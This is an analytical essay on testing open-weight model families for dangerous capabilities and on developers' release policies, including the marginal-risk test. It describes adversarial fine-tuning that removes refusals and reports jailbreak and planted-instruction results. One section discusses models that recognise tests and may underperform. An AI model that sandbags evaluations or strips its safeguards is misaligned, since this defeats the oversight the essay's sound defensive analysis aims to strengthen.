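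An open-weight model can now do this work too. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them as updates. The model's size is hardly a barrier to an attacker who can afford $1,000. A model that can't produce a working exploit is nearly useless for this purpose, even if millions of people can run it. The capability argument is convincing here, and probably also for biological weapons, where most would-be attackers lack expertise.

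Spam, simple phishing and fake comments, by contrast, only require a passable message. Improvements beyond that help less and less, as the small last gain in GPT-2's credibility scores suggested. The sender mostly needs a low cost per message and no provider who can close the account, and a small model on the sender's own computer meets both needs. Tse and colleagues warn that people running open-weight models locally can produce large amounts of text, images and video without the hidden labels that a hosted service can add, which makes the material harder to trace. Their warning covers open weights in general, but this is cheapest to do with a small model.

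The access argument is strongest for misuse that requires privacy but only a few answers, though it rests more on reasoning than on measurements of actual harm. A man who wants help stalking his former partner, for example, may not want to type his questions into a company's service. With some small models, he wouldn't have to remove any safeguards. In FAR.AI's tests, the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, unmodified from Alibaba's release, answered about three quarters of the requests about biological weapons. The smallest Llama models refused nearly all of them, so small size doesn't make weak refusals inevitable.

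A harm that now requires a strong model may also become possible with a small one. Breaking into a company's network currently takes a strong model, but if a model running on a gaming graphics card could do it, thousands of people could try it in private. The marginal risk of a new small model therefore depends on where people can run it as well as on what knowledge it adds. Qwen2.5 32B added little dangerous knowledge beyond what was already public in Llama 405B, but it made much of that knowledge available on an ordinary gaming computer, where nobody else could see how people used it.

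## Can tests of the largest model stand for the whole family?

A developer releasing a model in four sizes can test all four for dangerous capabilities, or test only the largest and assume that the others are less dangerous. Testing one model is much cheaper, especially when the tests involve adversarial fine-tuning, in which the developer trains its own model to be harmful to estimate how dangerous others could make it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies the computing power needed for this training as a particular obstacle to testing many open models.

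Testing only the largest model works fairly well for dangerous capabilities, as long as the developer checks a few assumptions, but the developer has to test refusals and other safety behaviour on every size.

### The inference and its assumptions

Let c(m) be the best score anyone could get out of model m on a test of some dangerous ability, with its safeguards removed, and let T be the danger threshold. The inference is then:

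if c(largest) < T, and c(smaller) ≤ c(largest) for every smaller model, then c(smaller) < T

The logic is sound, so the argument depends on whether the two conditions are true. That requires four assumptions:

- Ability on the tested task rises with size.
- The models share their training data and methods.
- No smaller model has tools, kinds of input or specialised training that the largest one lacks.
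- The testers got close to the best that the largest model can do.

These assumptions fail fairly often in real model families. Mistral's three Ministral base models all beat their larger parent model on a mathematics test. Meta's Code Llama had extra training on code, so a hacking test of the general-purpose Llama 2 70B would have been a poor guide to Code Llama's hacking ability.

The inference also works only if the largest model is below the threshold. If it is above, the smaller models could be on either side, and the developer has to test them to find out.

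### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI's threshold for gpt-oss was "High capability" in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The paper describes gpt-oss-120b as the more capable of the two gpt-oss models.

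The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. Their main method was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to zero without hurting its general ability.

For the biology version, they also trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, and gave it specialist biology data. Early tests had shown that it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they used another OpenAI model, o3, to insert errors into real protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

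They compared the result with human experts, with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High.

| Biology test | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
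| Correcting published protocols | Below the expert score of 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Written questions on making a biological threat | Above the expert score of about 20% | Worse | No clear difference |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | Below the score of a strong expert, 36.4% | Worse | Clearly better |

The fine-tuned model was good at answering written questions but much worse at finding out why an experiment had failed. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek with web access.

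For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. It still scored three points below o3 on professional-level challenges, according to OpenAI's model card. In five simulated networks, no model reached the goal without hints.

The hacking training made little difference. Wallace and colleagues explain that the original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and that most failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them.

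OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training. The company had asked SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as most urgent.

This is a serious attempt to find the upper limit of a model's ability, but the true limit could be higher. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, that it contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and that more elaborate tools might have helped the model. If the developer uses the larger model's score as the limit for both models, any underestimate for the 120b also applies to the 20b.

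### What this implies for gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI reports biology and hacking tests, with and without harmful fine-tuning, only for the 120b model. It tested the 20b model on general ability, refusals, resistance to manipulation, false answers and social bias.

We can check the first assumption against the general tests. OpenAI lists 19 ability scores for both models at their highest reasoning effort, and the 120b is ahead on all but one, a mathematics test on which the two score almost the same. The models also share a text dataset, similar training and the same tools. There is therefore good reason to use tests of the 120b to draw conclusions about the 20b.

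However, the 20b is closer to the 120b than their sizes suggest, particularly when both can use tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code:

| Test, at highest effort | 120b | 20b | 120b with tools | 20b with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92.5 | 91.7 | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 80.1 | 71.5 | 80.9 | 74.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.9 | 10.9 | 19.0 | 17.3 |
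| Codeforces (programming, rating) | 2463 | 2230 | 2622 | 2516 |

On the last three tests, tools reduce the larger model's lead by about a fifth to more than half. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the 120b leads by only 1.7 points, 62.4 to 60.7. The gap is wider in factual recall without web access. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions, the 120b answers 16.8% correctly and the 20b 6.7%.

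So the 120b's result is a comfortable upper limit for the 20b on tasks that depend on remembered facts, which probably include much of biology. The margin is smaller for hacking, since the 20b writes code nearly as well as the 120b. This hardly mattered in August 2025, when even the fine-tuned 120b failed the hacking tests on every simulated network, but it would matter for a family whose largest model had only narrowly passed its safety tests.

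*Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), an independent evaluation, reports that the 20b consistently beat the 120b on several benchmarks, including HumanEval, which tests writing short programs, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge. OpenAI reported the opposite order on MMLU, with the 120b ahead by 4.0 to 5.5 points across all three levels of reasoning effort.

The set-up may explain the conflict. OpenAI trained both models on its own prompt format and warns that they need it to perform at their best. Their scores also change a great deal with the number of tokens they use for reasoning. If a poor set-up can put the 120b behind the 20b, a developer that tests only its largest model, and does so badly, could set an upper limit for the family that its smaller model exceeds.

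OpenAI argued that releasing the 120b added little risk because other open models were already about as good in biology. That argument is harder to extend to the 20b, which can run on a laptop, because those other models are all far too large to do so. Someone who wants to keep their questions private would compare the 20b with other models that run on a laptop, and OpenAI did not report that comparison. The 20b could be below the danger threshold and still be a large advance over what laptops could run before.

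OpenAI later applied the gpt-oss result to gpt-oss-safeguard, models it fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content according to a written policy. This inference from a model to its derivative holds if the extra training added nothing useful for biology or hacking, which seems likely because classifying content has little to do with either. The same inference would fail for a version fine-tuned on laboratory protocols or software flaws, even though it would have the same number of parameters.

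### How Thinking Machines tested both Inkling models

Thinking Machines ran adversarial fine-tuning tests on both Inkling and Inkling-Small. It trained versions of each to comply with harmful requests, then tested their knowledge and practical ability in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reports that neither offered new help with these tasks and that both remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

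The company also ran three sets of internal tests on the models as released:

- dangerous knowledge and the ability to apply it in realistic settings
- direct requests for harmful content, and misuse of the models as agents with tools
- harmful prompts paired with harmless ones that look similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio

Thinking Machines says both models' results were in line with those of other open-weight models, but its account of the tests includes no scores.

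Four outside organisations tested for different problems before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI studied how the model treats vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tested for help with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognised when it was being tested.

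Thinking Machines writes that it gave these organisations early access to "Inkling", then says they did not find the safeguards of Inkling or Inkling-Small meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models. At least one of them therefore seems to have examined the smaller model. The company doesn't say which, so it is unclear whether anyone outside the company tested Inkling-Small on hacking or weapons.

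The case for testing both sizes was stronger here than with gpt-oss, because the two models were almost level in general ability and the larger one might not be ahead on every dangerous task. Thinking Machines also finished Inkling-Small later, and better data or methods can make a newer, smaller model more capable than an older, larger one.

But Thinking Machines describes a weaker attack than OpenAI's. It trained its models to stop refusing, while OpenAI also trained its 120b model to get better at dangerous tasks. Wallace and colleagues found that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from training with the web browser, so a test that only removes refusals could miss part of what an attacker would gain.

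Thinking Machines tested more sizes, while OpenAI tested one size more intensively. OpenAI's choice gives a better estimate of the worst case for the same money in a family like gpt-oss, where the models share their training and differ clearly in knowledge. For two models as close as the Inklings, testing only one intensively would have left a significant gap in the safety evidence.

### Why safety behaviour needs a test at every size

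The upper limit on a large model's capabilities also applies to a smaller one, because the smaller model usually knows less. The same reasoning doesn't apply to refusals. Developers train models to refuse late in the training process, and a small model can learn this less thoroughly or refuse the wrong requests. A larger model may be better at recognising a disguised harmful request, but also better at following a complicated prompt meant to manipulate it.

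In FAR.AI's tests, the relationship between model size and refusals differed between families. The smallest Qwen2.5 models complied most often, but among the Llama models, the 70B did. OpenAI's figures for gpt-oss are also mixed. The scores below are the percentage of cases in which the model behaved safely.

| Safety test | 120b | 20b |
|---|---|---|
| Requests involving personal data | 88.8 | 92.1 |
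| Extremism | 93.2 | 95.1 |
| Keeping the operator's instructions secret | 83.2 | 88.1 |
| Help with violent crime | 81.7 | 74.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 96.7 | 86.6 |
| Resisting a planted instruction | 78.0 | 63.9 |
| Withholding a phrase the app's developer has forbidden | 90.9 | 66.1 |

On OpenAI's harder set of content tests, which imitates real conversations, the 20b does better than the 120b in 3 of the 11 categories and worse in 8. Some of the differences are large. The 20b gives unsafe answers about minors 13.4% of the time, against 3.3% for the 120b, and a user can trick it into saying a forbidden phrase in about a third of attempts, against one in eleven for the 120b.

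Older, easier tests would have hidden much of this. On OpenAI's standard content tests, both models score above 94% in every category. On a test with known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), their scores are within two points of each other. A developer that ran only those tests on the small model could wrongly conclude that the large model's results cover it.

Reliability also changes with size. On SimpleQA, the 20b gives a false answer to 91.4% of questions and the 120b to 78.2%. The higher error rate makes the small model less useful to a would-be attacker, since a wrong step in a protocol can ruin months of work, but more dangerous to someone asking about a medicine.

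Safety behaviour matters less in an open-weight model than in a hosted one, since users can remove it. But most users don't, so a company that builds a homework helper on the 20b gets the 20b's refusals, not the 120b's. Weaknesses in a small open model can also affect a closed model in the same family. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models, which are harder to probe directly because the provider monitors them. Models in the same family are likely to be similar, so a developer that publishes the small sizes and sells access to the largest has an extra reason to test the small ones for jailbreaks.

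### Do larger models recognise tests?

Using tests of the largest model to judge the whole family assumes that its score reflects its real ability. If the largest model detects that it is being tested, it might perform below its ability, and a smaller model could score higher because it doesn't detect the test.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) looked for signs that models with 0.27B to 70B parameters recognize when they are being tested. The researchers gave each model prompts that resembled either a test or ordinary use, and recorded the numbers passing through each layer. For each layer, they used the average difference between the numbers for the two kinds of prompt as a "probe", a direction that should separate tests from ordinary use. They then tried the probes on 400 other prompts.

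The researchers measured success with the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen test prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The best probe's distance from 0.5 grew with model size, and they describe the growth as a power law, a regular curve that would let them forecast the result for larger models.

The evidence is too weak to call this a "law". The researchers say they studied 15 models in four families, but they name only ten: five Gemma 3 models, two Phi-3 models, two Llama 3.1 models and gpt-oss-20b. They also tested Qwen2.5, whose signal did not rise with size, but left it out of the main analysis because its results looked anomalous. They link the anomaly to earlier reports that Qwen models had been trained on test data. Gemma 3 27B, the largest in its family, was also an outlier.

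Some of the increase may come from the method. The researchers report the score from each model's best layer, and larger models usually have more layers, which gives them more chances at a high score. The probes may also be detecting the style of exam questions, which a model can represent without representing that it is being tested.

More importantly, the study measured only what happens inside the models, so it doesn't show that any model gave worse answers because it recognised a test. It gives developers a reason to check the largest model's results more carefully, but it isn't evidence that those results are wrong.

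Developers can check whether a model is performing below its ability in two ways that take fairly little work. One is to fine-tune the model with rewards for correct answers, as OpenAI did. This should make it harder for the model to keep underperforming, but only if it sometimes gives the better answer during training. The other is to compare sizes, which requires testing more than one. If scores on harmless science questions rise steadily from the smallest model to the largest, but scores on dangerous biology fall at the largest, either the test is flawed or the largest model is underperforming.

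### How common such testing is

Most developers of open-weight models never reach the choice between OpenAI's approach and that of Thinking Machines. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research institute RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. They argue that existing practices, mostly designed for closed models, don't account for the distinct risks of open weights, and they propose replacing them with "proportional evaluation".

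Only one of the 37 families fulfilled all four approaches, numbered PE1 to PE4. Most, meaning at least 19, fulfilled none, so at most 17 fulfilled some but not all. The period studied includes the release of gpt-oss but ends before the release of Inkling.

The count is by family, so it doesn't show how many developers tested every size. The review also depends on what developers disclose, and some may have run tests they didn't report. But the result fits with Wallace and colleagues, who say that developers of earlier releases estimated harm by reporting how often the published model refused unsafe prompts.

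### A testing plan for four sizes

Suppose a developer wants to publish models of 200B, 40B, 12B and 3B parameters. It trained the 200B and the 40B on the same data and distilled the 12B and the 3B from the 200B. The 12B also accepts images, and the 3B had extra training as a coding agent. Running the full adversarial fine-tuning test on all four models in both biology and hacking would take eight tests, which would cost too much.

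The developer starts with a cheap screening test, removing the refusals from all four models and giving each the same biology and hacking tasks, with the tools an attacker would use. The scores here are invented. Their margin of error is 4 points either way, and the danger threshold is 60.

| | 200B | 40B | 12B, with images | 3B, for coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology score in screening | 46 | 37 | 43 | 15 |
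| Hacking score in screening | 38 | 27 | 16 | 22 |
| Full fine-tuning test in biology | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Full fine-tuning test in hacking | Yes | No | No | No |
| Refusals, jailbreaks, conflicting instructions, false answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison with open models that run on the same hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 200B gets the full test in both biology and hacking. A smaller model gets it only in a field where its screening score is within 8 points (twice the margin of error) of the 200B's. The 12B qualifies in biology. Its ability to take images as input may explain its score, since OpenAI noted that the text-only gpt-oss was of limited use for laboratory work that depends on vision. Coding training lifts the 3B above the 12B in hacking, but it still scores 16 points below the 200B and doesn't qualify. The developer therefore runs three full tests instead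 of eight.

Suppose the full test raises the 200B from 46 to 54 in biology and the 12B from 43 to 50, both still below 60. The 40B had no full test, but even if it gained twice as much from the training as the 200B did, it would reach only 53. In hacking, the 200B rises from 38 to 41, and the 3B would have to gain 38 points to reach the threshold. The inference is safe here because the margins are wide. If the 200B had reached 59, a careful developer would test the 40B as well.

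If the 200B had reached 63, the developer could not draw any definite conclusion about the other models from that result, and would have to test the 40B fully before publishing it. The developer's release policy would then determine what it should do with each size.

The developer should run the tests of safety behaviour on every size and on any quantized copies it publishes. These tests take far fewer resources than the fine-tuning tests, so there is little excuse for skipping them. For the 12B, they have to include harmful requests made through images.

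### What should trigger a retest

Test results describe the particular weights and tools that were tested. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and warn that their numbers are not exactly comparable with those for the released model. A small change in the last weeks before release probably doesn't matter much, but some changes do.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist for the documents that developers publish with their models. The checklist covers whether the developer evaluated safety again after adding synthetic data, after distillation and after preference tuning (training on people's or programs' choices between answers), and whether they compared the result with the base model and checked if safety had got worse. The paper states that safety properties don't automatically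 transfer to derivatives.

The checklist is about safety behaviour. Combined with the assumptions behind the capability inference, it suggests these rules for the four-size family:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Preference tuning, or any new training meant to change the model's behaviour | Safety tests on the changed size |
| Quantization or pruning by the developer | Safety tests and the screening test on the changed copy |
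| A new small model distilled from the largest | Safety tests and the screening test on the new model |
| New training on biology, chemistry, hacking or long agent tasks | The full fine-tuning test in the affected field |
| A new tool or kind of input | Screening with that tool or input, then the full test if the model comes close to the largest |
| A much better public method of fine-tuning or of running agents | The full test on the largest model, and screening on the rest |

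The rule about new training would have caught Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which became much better at hacking through further training without growing at all.

The release of a rival's model is a different kind of trigger. It is a reason to redo the comparison with other open models, but the absolute threshold should stay where it was. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 appeared while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss, and adding them to the comparison made the marginal risk of gpt-oss look smaller. Wallace and colleagues caution that if every developer compares its model only with the latest open release, open models could pass the danger threshold through a series of small steps, with no single release standing out.

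After publication, the developer can still use a retest to decide whether to publish the next size and to warn companies that have built products on the sizes already out.

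## What do release policies require, and do they judge a model or a family?

A test result can settle whether to release a model only if the developer has decided which results would be too dangerous. Many large developers specify this in frontier safety policies, which became common after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes these policies as if-then commitments, in which the developer takes certain precautions if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. The paper adds that it's unclear whether developers would keep these commitments under pressure.

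The policies mostly judge one model at a time and contain little about smaller models in the same family. Five documents from 2025 and 2026 show how the policies differ. Tse and colleagues wrote recommendations for any developer of a powerful open-weight model. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, last revised in April 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cover both companies' open and closed models. OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework to gpt-oss. Thinking Machines explained its decision on the Inkling models in a July 2026 statement, which it calls a high-level framework and not a complete release standard.

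| | What it judges | Threshold | Main evidence | Who decides | If the model crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues | A model, plus the modified copies others could make | Exposure to harm exceeds what society can absorb | Worst-case fine-tuning, comparison with existing models | The developer's own committees | Restricted access or no release |
| Meta | A "Frontier AI" model | It could substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Tests after training in the dangerous field | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Safeguards must first bring the risk down |
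| Google DeepMind | All versions from one main training run | A "critical capability level" | Early-warning tests, then a written safety case | An unnamed "governance function" | Safeguards and secure weights, with an exception for open releases |
| OpenAI, for gpt-oss | gpt-oss-120b | "High" capability | Worst-case fine-tuning, comparison with open models | Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |
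| Thinking Machines | Both Inkling models together | Material risk beyond existing open models | Worst-case fine-tuning, outside testers | Not stated | More restricted access |

### Which sizes the policies cover

Meta applies its framework only to models it classifies as Frontier AI. A model qualifies if Meta used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it, or if it is likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones. It also qualifies if it is likely to match a model that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards.

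Small models will rarely reach the compute threshold. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token, the 30B Muse Glimmer would need about 556 trillion tokens to reach it, fifteen times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. A distilled model is also usually weaker than its teacher, so it is unlikely to set a new high for capability in a dangerous field. The remaining criterion would cover a small model that matched a large one already found dangerous, but a model that came close without matching it could fall outside the framework.

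Meta presumes that a model with minor modifications, such as light fine-tuning or added tools, has the same risk rating as the original. It doesn't say whether a pruned or distilled model counts as a modification.

Google DeepMind treats two versions as one model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Under this rule, a quantized copy would count as the same model as its original, while gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b would be separate models because OpenAI trained them in separate runs. Ministral 3 would be harder to classify because Mistral made all three sizes by cutting down a larger model, but then trained each one on at least a trillion more tokens.

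The framework mainly covers models whose general abilities are near or above those of Google's other models. For the rest, Google DeepMind says it "may" run a preliminary check on whether a model needs the full tests, based on things like its origin, size, kinds of input and benchmark scores. A small Gemma model might get that check, but the framework doesn't require it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gave its conclusion about gpt-oss-120b, and the company released gpt-oss-20b alongside the larger model. Thinking Machines tested both its models but stated a single conclusion, about "releasing Inkling". Neither company explains what it would do if one size passed and the other failed.

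The framework from Tse and colleagues has no rule for smaller sizes. It applies only to models near the frontier in some dangerous field, partly to avoid burdening other developers. Tse and colleagues want developers to consider what outsiders might make from the weights by fine-tuning, pruning or distilling them. The risk assessment for a published 200B model should therefore cover an 8B model that an outsider might distil from it. The framework doesn't cover how developers should assess an 8B model they distil themselves.

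### The Concordia AI and Z.ai method

Concordia AI and Z.ai started from an earlier framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Lab, which assumes that the developer controls how people use the model. They kept its "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes in fields such as hacking, biological threats and large-scale manipulation, and its "yellow lines", which are early warnings. They then added a way to decide how much extra margin open weights need. The developer considers four dimensions:

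- Deployment environment: where people will use the model, and what oversight there is. With public weights this could be a hospital, a bank or somebody's bedroom.
- Threat source: who or what could cause harm. This includes attackers with very different skills and budgets, but also operators' mistakes and the side effects of fine-tuning.
- Enabling capability: what the model could help someone do after a well-resourced attacker has fine-tuned it.
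- Societal resilience: how well a society could withstand the harm and recover, for example because companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders.

The first three determine how much risk the release creates, and the fourth, resilience, determines how much risk is acceptable. The model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds that level. A model that finds software flaws might therefore be acceptable to publish only once most organisations install security fixes within days.

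The developer judges the four dimensions together, without scoring or weighting them, so two careful reviewers could easily disagree. It's also unclear whose resilience counts. Tse and colleagues refer to "the receiving society", but published model weights become available in every country at once, so a cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared country.

Tse and colleagues' argument for lower capability thresholds follows from the first two dimensions. A developer that hosts its own model can use controls to keep a fairly dangerous ability from doing much harm. If it publishes the weights, it loses these controls, and every kind of attacker gets the model at the same time. The same ability is then more likely to cause harm, so the developer should treat the model as dangerous at a lower level of ability. Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the thresholds should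 be.

The argument is sound, but a developer could count the risk of fine-tuning twice. Suppose a model scores 42 on a biology test as released and 54 after adversarial fine-tuning. A developer that uses the score of 54 has already allowed for attackers who fine-tune the model. It still has reason to lower the threshold because it can't monitor or ban users, but it shouldn't lower it further for fine-tuning.

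Meta uses the same threshold for hosted and open models, but it makes the test harder for open ones by fine-tuning the model first. For hacking, it starts with simple exercises and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the success rate stays below 75% in every category, Meta considers the risk moderate or lower. Otherwise, it provisionally rates the model "high" and holds back that form of release until it has run more realistic tests. Because of the fine-tuning, the same model could pass for hosted use but fail for open release.

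Tse and colleagues then place the model in one of three zones, according to the risk that remains after safeguards:

| Zone | Remaining risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if others remove the safeguards or fine-tune the model for harm | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict access or widen it in stages |
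| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line | Suspend the release and evaluate again |

The choice between open and closed weights matters most in the yellow zone. A developer can offer a closed yellow-zone model to the public with identity checks, filters and monitoring. None of these work on a downloaded copy, so in practice a yellow rating means the developer shouldn't release the weights to everyone yet.

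Fine-tuning can often remove a model's safety training, so Tse and colleagues want developers to report more uncertainty about the remaining risk from an open model than from a hosted one. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, its developer can't recall it, so hosting platforms and other defenders have to limit the damage.

### What companies do at the threshold

Meta's framework of February 2025 had a stricter rule for dangerous models than the 2026 version. A high rating meant "do not release" and a critical rating meant "stop". Meta can now go ahead in both cases if it shows that safeguards have brought the risk down to moderate or lower. But it also lowered the threshold for a high rating, so a model now only has to contribute substantially to a catastrophe rather than be essential to one.

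For open weights, Meta says it will test safeguards against attackers who can train the model further. Few safeguards survive that, so a high rating should rule out publishing the weights. The framework's example criteria for biology are less reassuring. They include refusing or safely answering at least 80% of the requests in one test, and 40% when the tester uses typical attacks. Meeting those thresholds is some evidence that a hosted model is safe, but little evidence that its weights are safe to publish. Meta does say it may set stricter criteria depending on how it deploys a model.

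Under Meta's April framework, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve a model, test it further or require more safeguards. Patience reports in *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026) that in August Meta announced an independent board structure for model releases. This could be a significant change if the board can block a release, because the April framework gives no outsider a vote.

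Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Meta promised on the same occasion to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Under Meta's framework, a model that moves from closed to open release needs an updated safety report. A company will find it awkward to fail a model after announcing its release, so it would be better to finish the review before the announcement.

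OpenAI tested the standard gpt-oss-120b in three fields: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It ran adversarial fine-tuning only in the first two, where it thought this could plausibly raise the model to High capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk from models at that level. Since OpenAI can't add safeguards to weights that people have downloaded, a High result would have been hard to reconcile with releasing them.

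Google DeepMind's policy leaves the most room for judgement. A model reaches one of its critical levels if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks to cause severe additional harm. The policy recommends strong protection against theft of such a model's weights. But Google DeepMind can waive this if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks" and finds the remaining risk of misuse acceptable. A Google model could therefore reach a critical level and still be released with open weights under the policy.

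### The marginal-risk test

The marginal-risk test compares a new model with what people can already get. The model passes if its best score on a dangerous task, without safeguards, is not much higher than the best score of any model already available. Suppose the best open model scores 50 in biology. A new one that scores 51 passes, because an attacker who couldn't download it would download the existing one and lose almost nothing.

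The test is useful because it measures what the decision will change. A developer that withholds a model much like those already public gives up the benefits of openness and prevents hardly any misuse. Thinking Machines relied mainly on this argument for Inkling, and OpenAI used it in biology after finding that gpt-oss-120b was below High. Meta may apply something similar informally. Unnamed sources told Axios in April 2026 that Meta wanted to make sure open versions of its new models didn't add new levels of safety risk (*Scoop*, 2026).

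The result depends on the choice of b. OpenAI and Thinking Machines compared their models with other open-weight models. Tse and colleagues also compare with closed models, and decide how much testing a model needs by how far it is from the closed frontier. Models beyond that frontier get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while models well below it need only simplified checks. This could be too lenient for a model that trails the closed frontier but is more capable than every other open model. Closed models may be stronger, but their providers can monitor and ban users, which makes them less useful to someone planning an attack.

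The developer also has to measure b fairly. On one set of biology questions, OpenAI gave its own models web access but ran three rival open models without web access or adversarial fine-tuning. The rivals would probably have scored higher under equal conditions. This difference made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison, so the error was on the safe side. A developer that tested its rivals more thoroughly than its own model would get a falsely reassuring result.

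### Many small additions

The main objection to the marginal-risk test, which Wallace and colleagues also raised, is that small additions accumulate. Suppose developers agree that a score of 60 is dangerous and that a gain of 3 points is too small to matter. The best open model scores 46. Five developers then publish models scoring 49, 52, 55, 58 and 61, one after another. Each adds only 3 points to what was available, so none looks reckless and all five pass, even though the last scores above 60.

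Tse and colleagues accept the objection and reply that developers should periodically review whether the overall trend has shifted the appropriate threshold for release. This helps only if the review looks at the whole trend, because merely updating the comparison to include the latest models would repeat the mistake. The framework doesn't specify how often to hold a review, and elsewhere it allows thresholds to rise as defenders get better at finding threats.

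It would be more reliable to compare each release with a fixed baseline as well as the moving one. The fixed baseline could be the models available on a certain date. With that baseline set at 46 and a total allowance of 10 points, the model scoring 58 would fail, one step before the danger line. Meta and Google DeepMind define dangerous capabilities against an even older baseline, which is what people could do without generative AI. By that standard, other companies' releases don't make a capability any less dangerous.

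Google DeepMind does, however, allow the moving comparison later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It can then take into account that other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. The fifth developer in the example could use that clause to publish a 61 if a rival had just published a 60.

A fixed baseline also has a drawback. The developer whose model scores 58 could fairly complain that a model scoring 55 is already public, so holding its own back prevents only 3 points of additional danger, and someone else may publish a 58 next month. One company therefore can't solve the problem of accumulation alone. Google DeepMind makes a similar point about its own safeguards, which it thinks will protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt similar ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* notes that developers often struggle to establish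 a shared baseline. It adds that although government bodies recognise withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards, there is no clear mechanism for triggering it.

### A family with one dangerous member

Whether a policy judges each model or the whole family matters most when the sizes get different results. In an invented example, a developer measures the biology scores of a family of four sizes after adversarial fine-tuning. The best open model already available scores 50, the danger threshold is 60, and the developer counts a gain of more than 3 points as material.

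| | 200B | 40B | 12B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 58 | 49 | 41 | 22 |
| Compared with the best open model | +8 | −1 | −9 | −28 |
| Marginal-risk test | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Danger threshold of 60 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A policy that judges the family by its largest member would block all four models under the marginal-risk test, including three that add no marginal risk. Users would lose a lot, and the policy would prevent very little harm. If the developer judges each model separately, it can publish the three smaller ones and keep the 200B on its own servers, which would be a selective release by size with a real safety reason.

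The five documents would probably lead to different decisions about the 200B. Thinking Machines' approach would keep it at an earlier stage of access. Tse and colleagues' approach would do the same if the developer set its threshold for open weights at, say, 55, which would put the model in the yellow zone. Meta and Google DeepMind use thresholds that don't depend on rivals' models, so a score of 58 would pass. It might still prompt a closer look at Google DeepMind, which sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels. OpenAI checked gpt-oss against its High threshold first and then considered marginal risk, and it isn't clear whether a bad result on marginal risk alone would have stopped the release.

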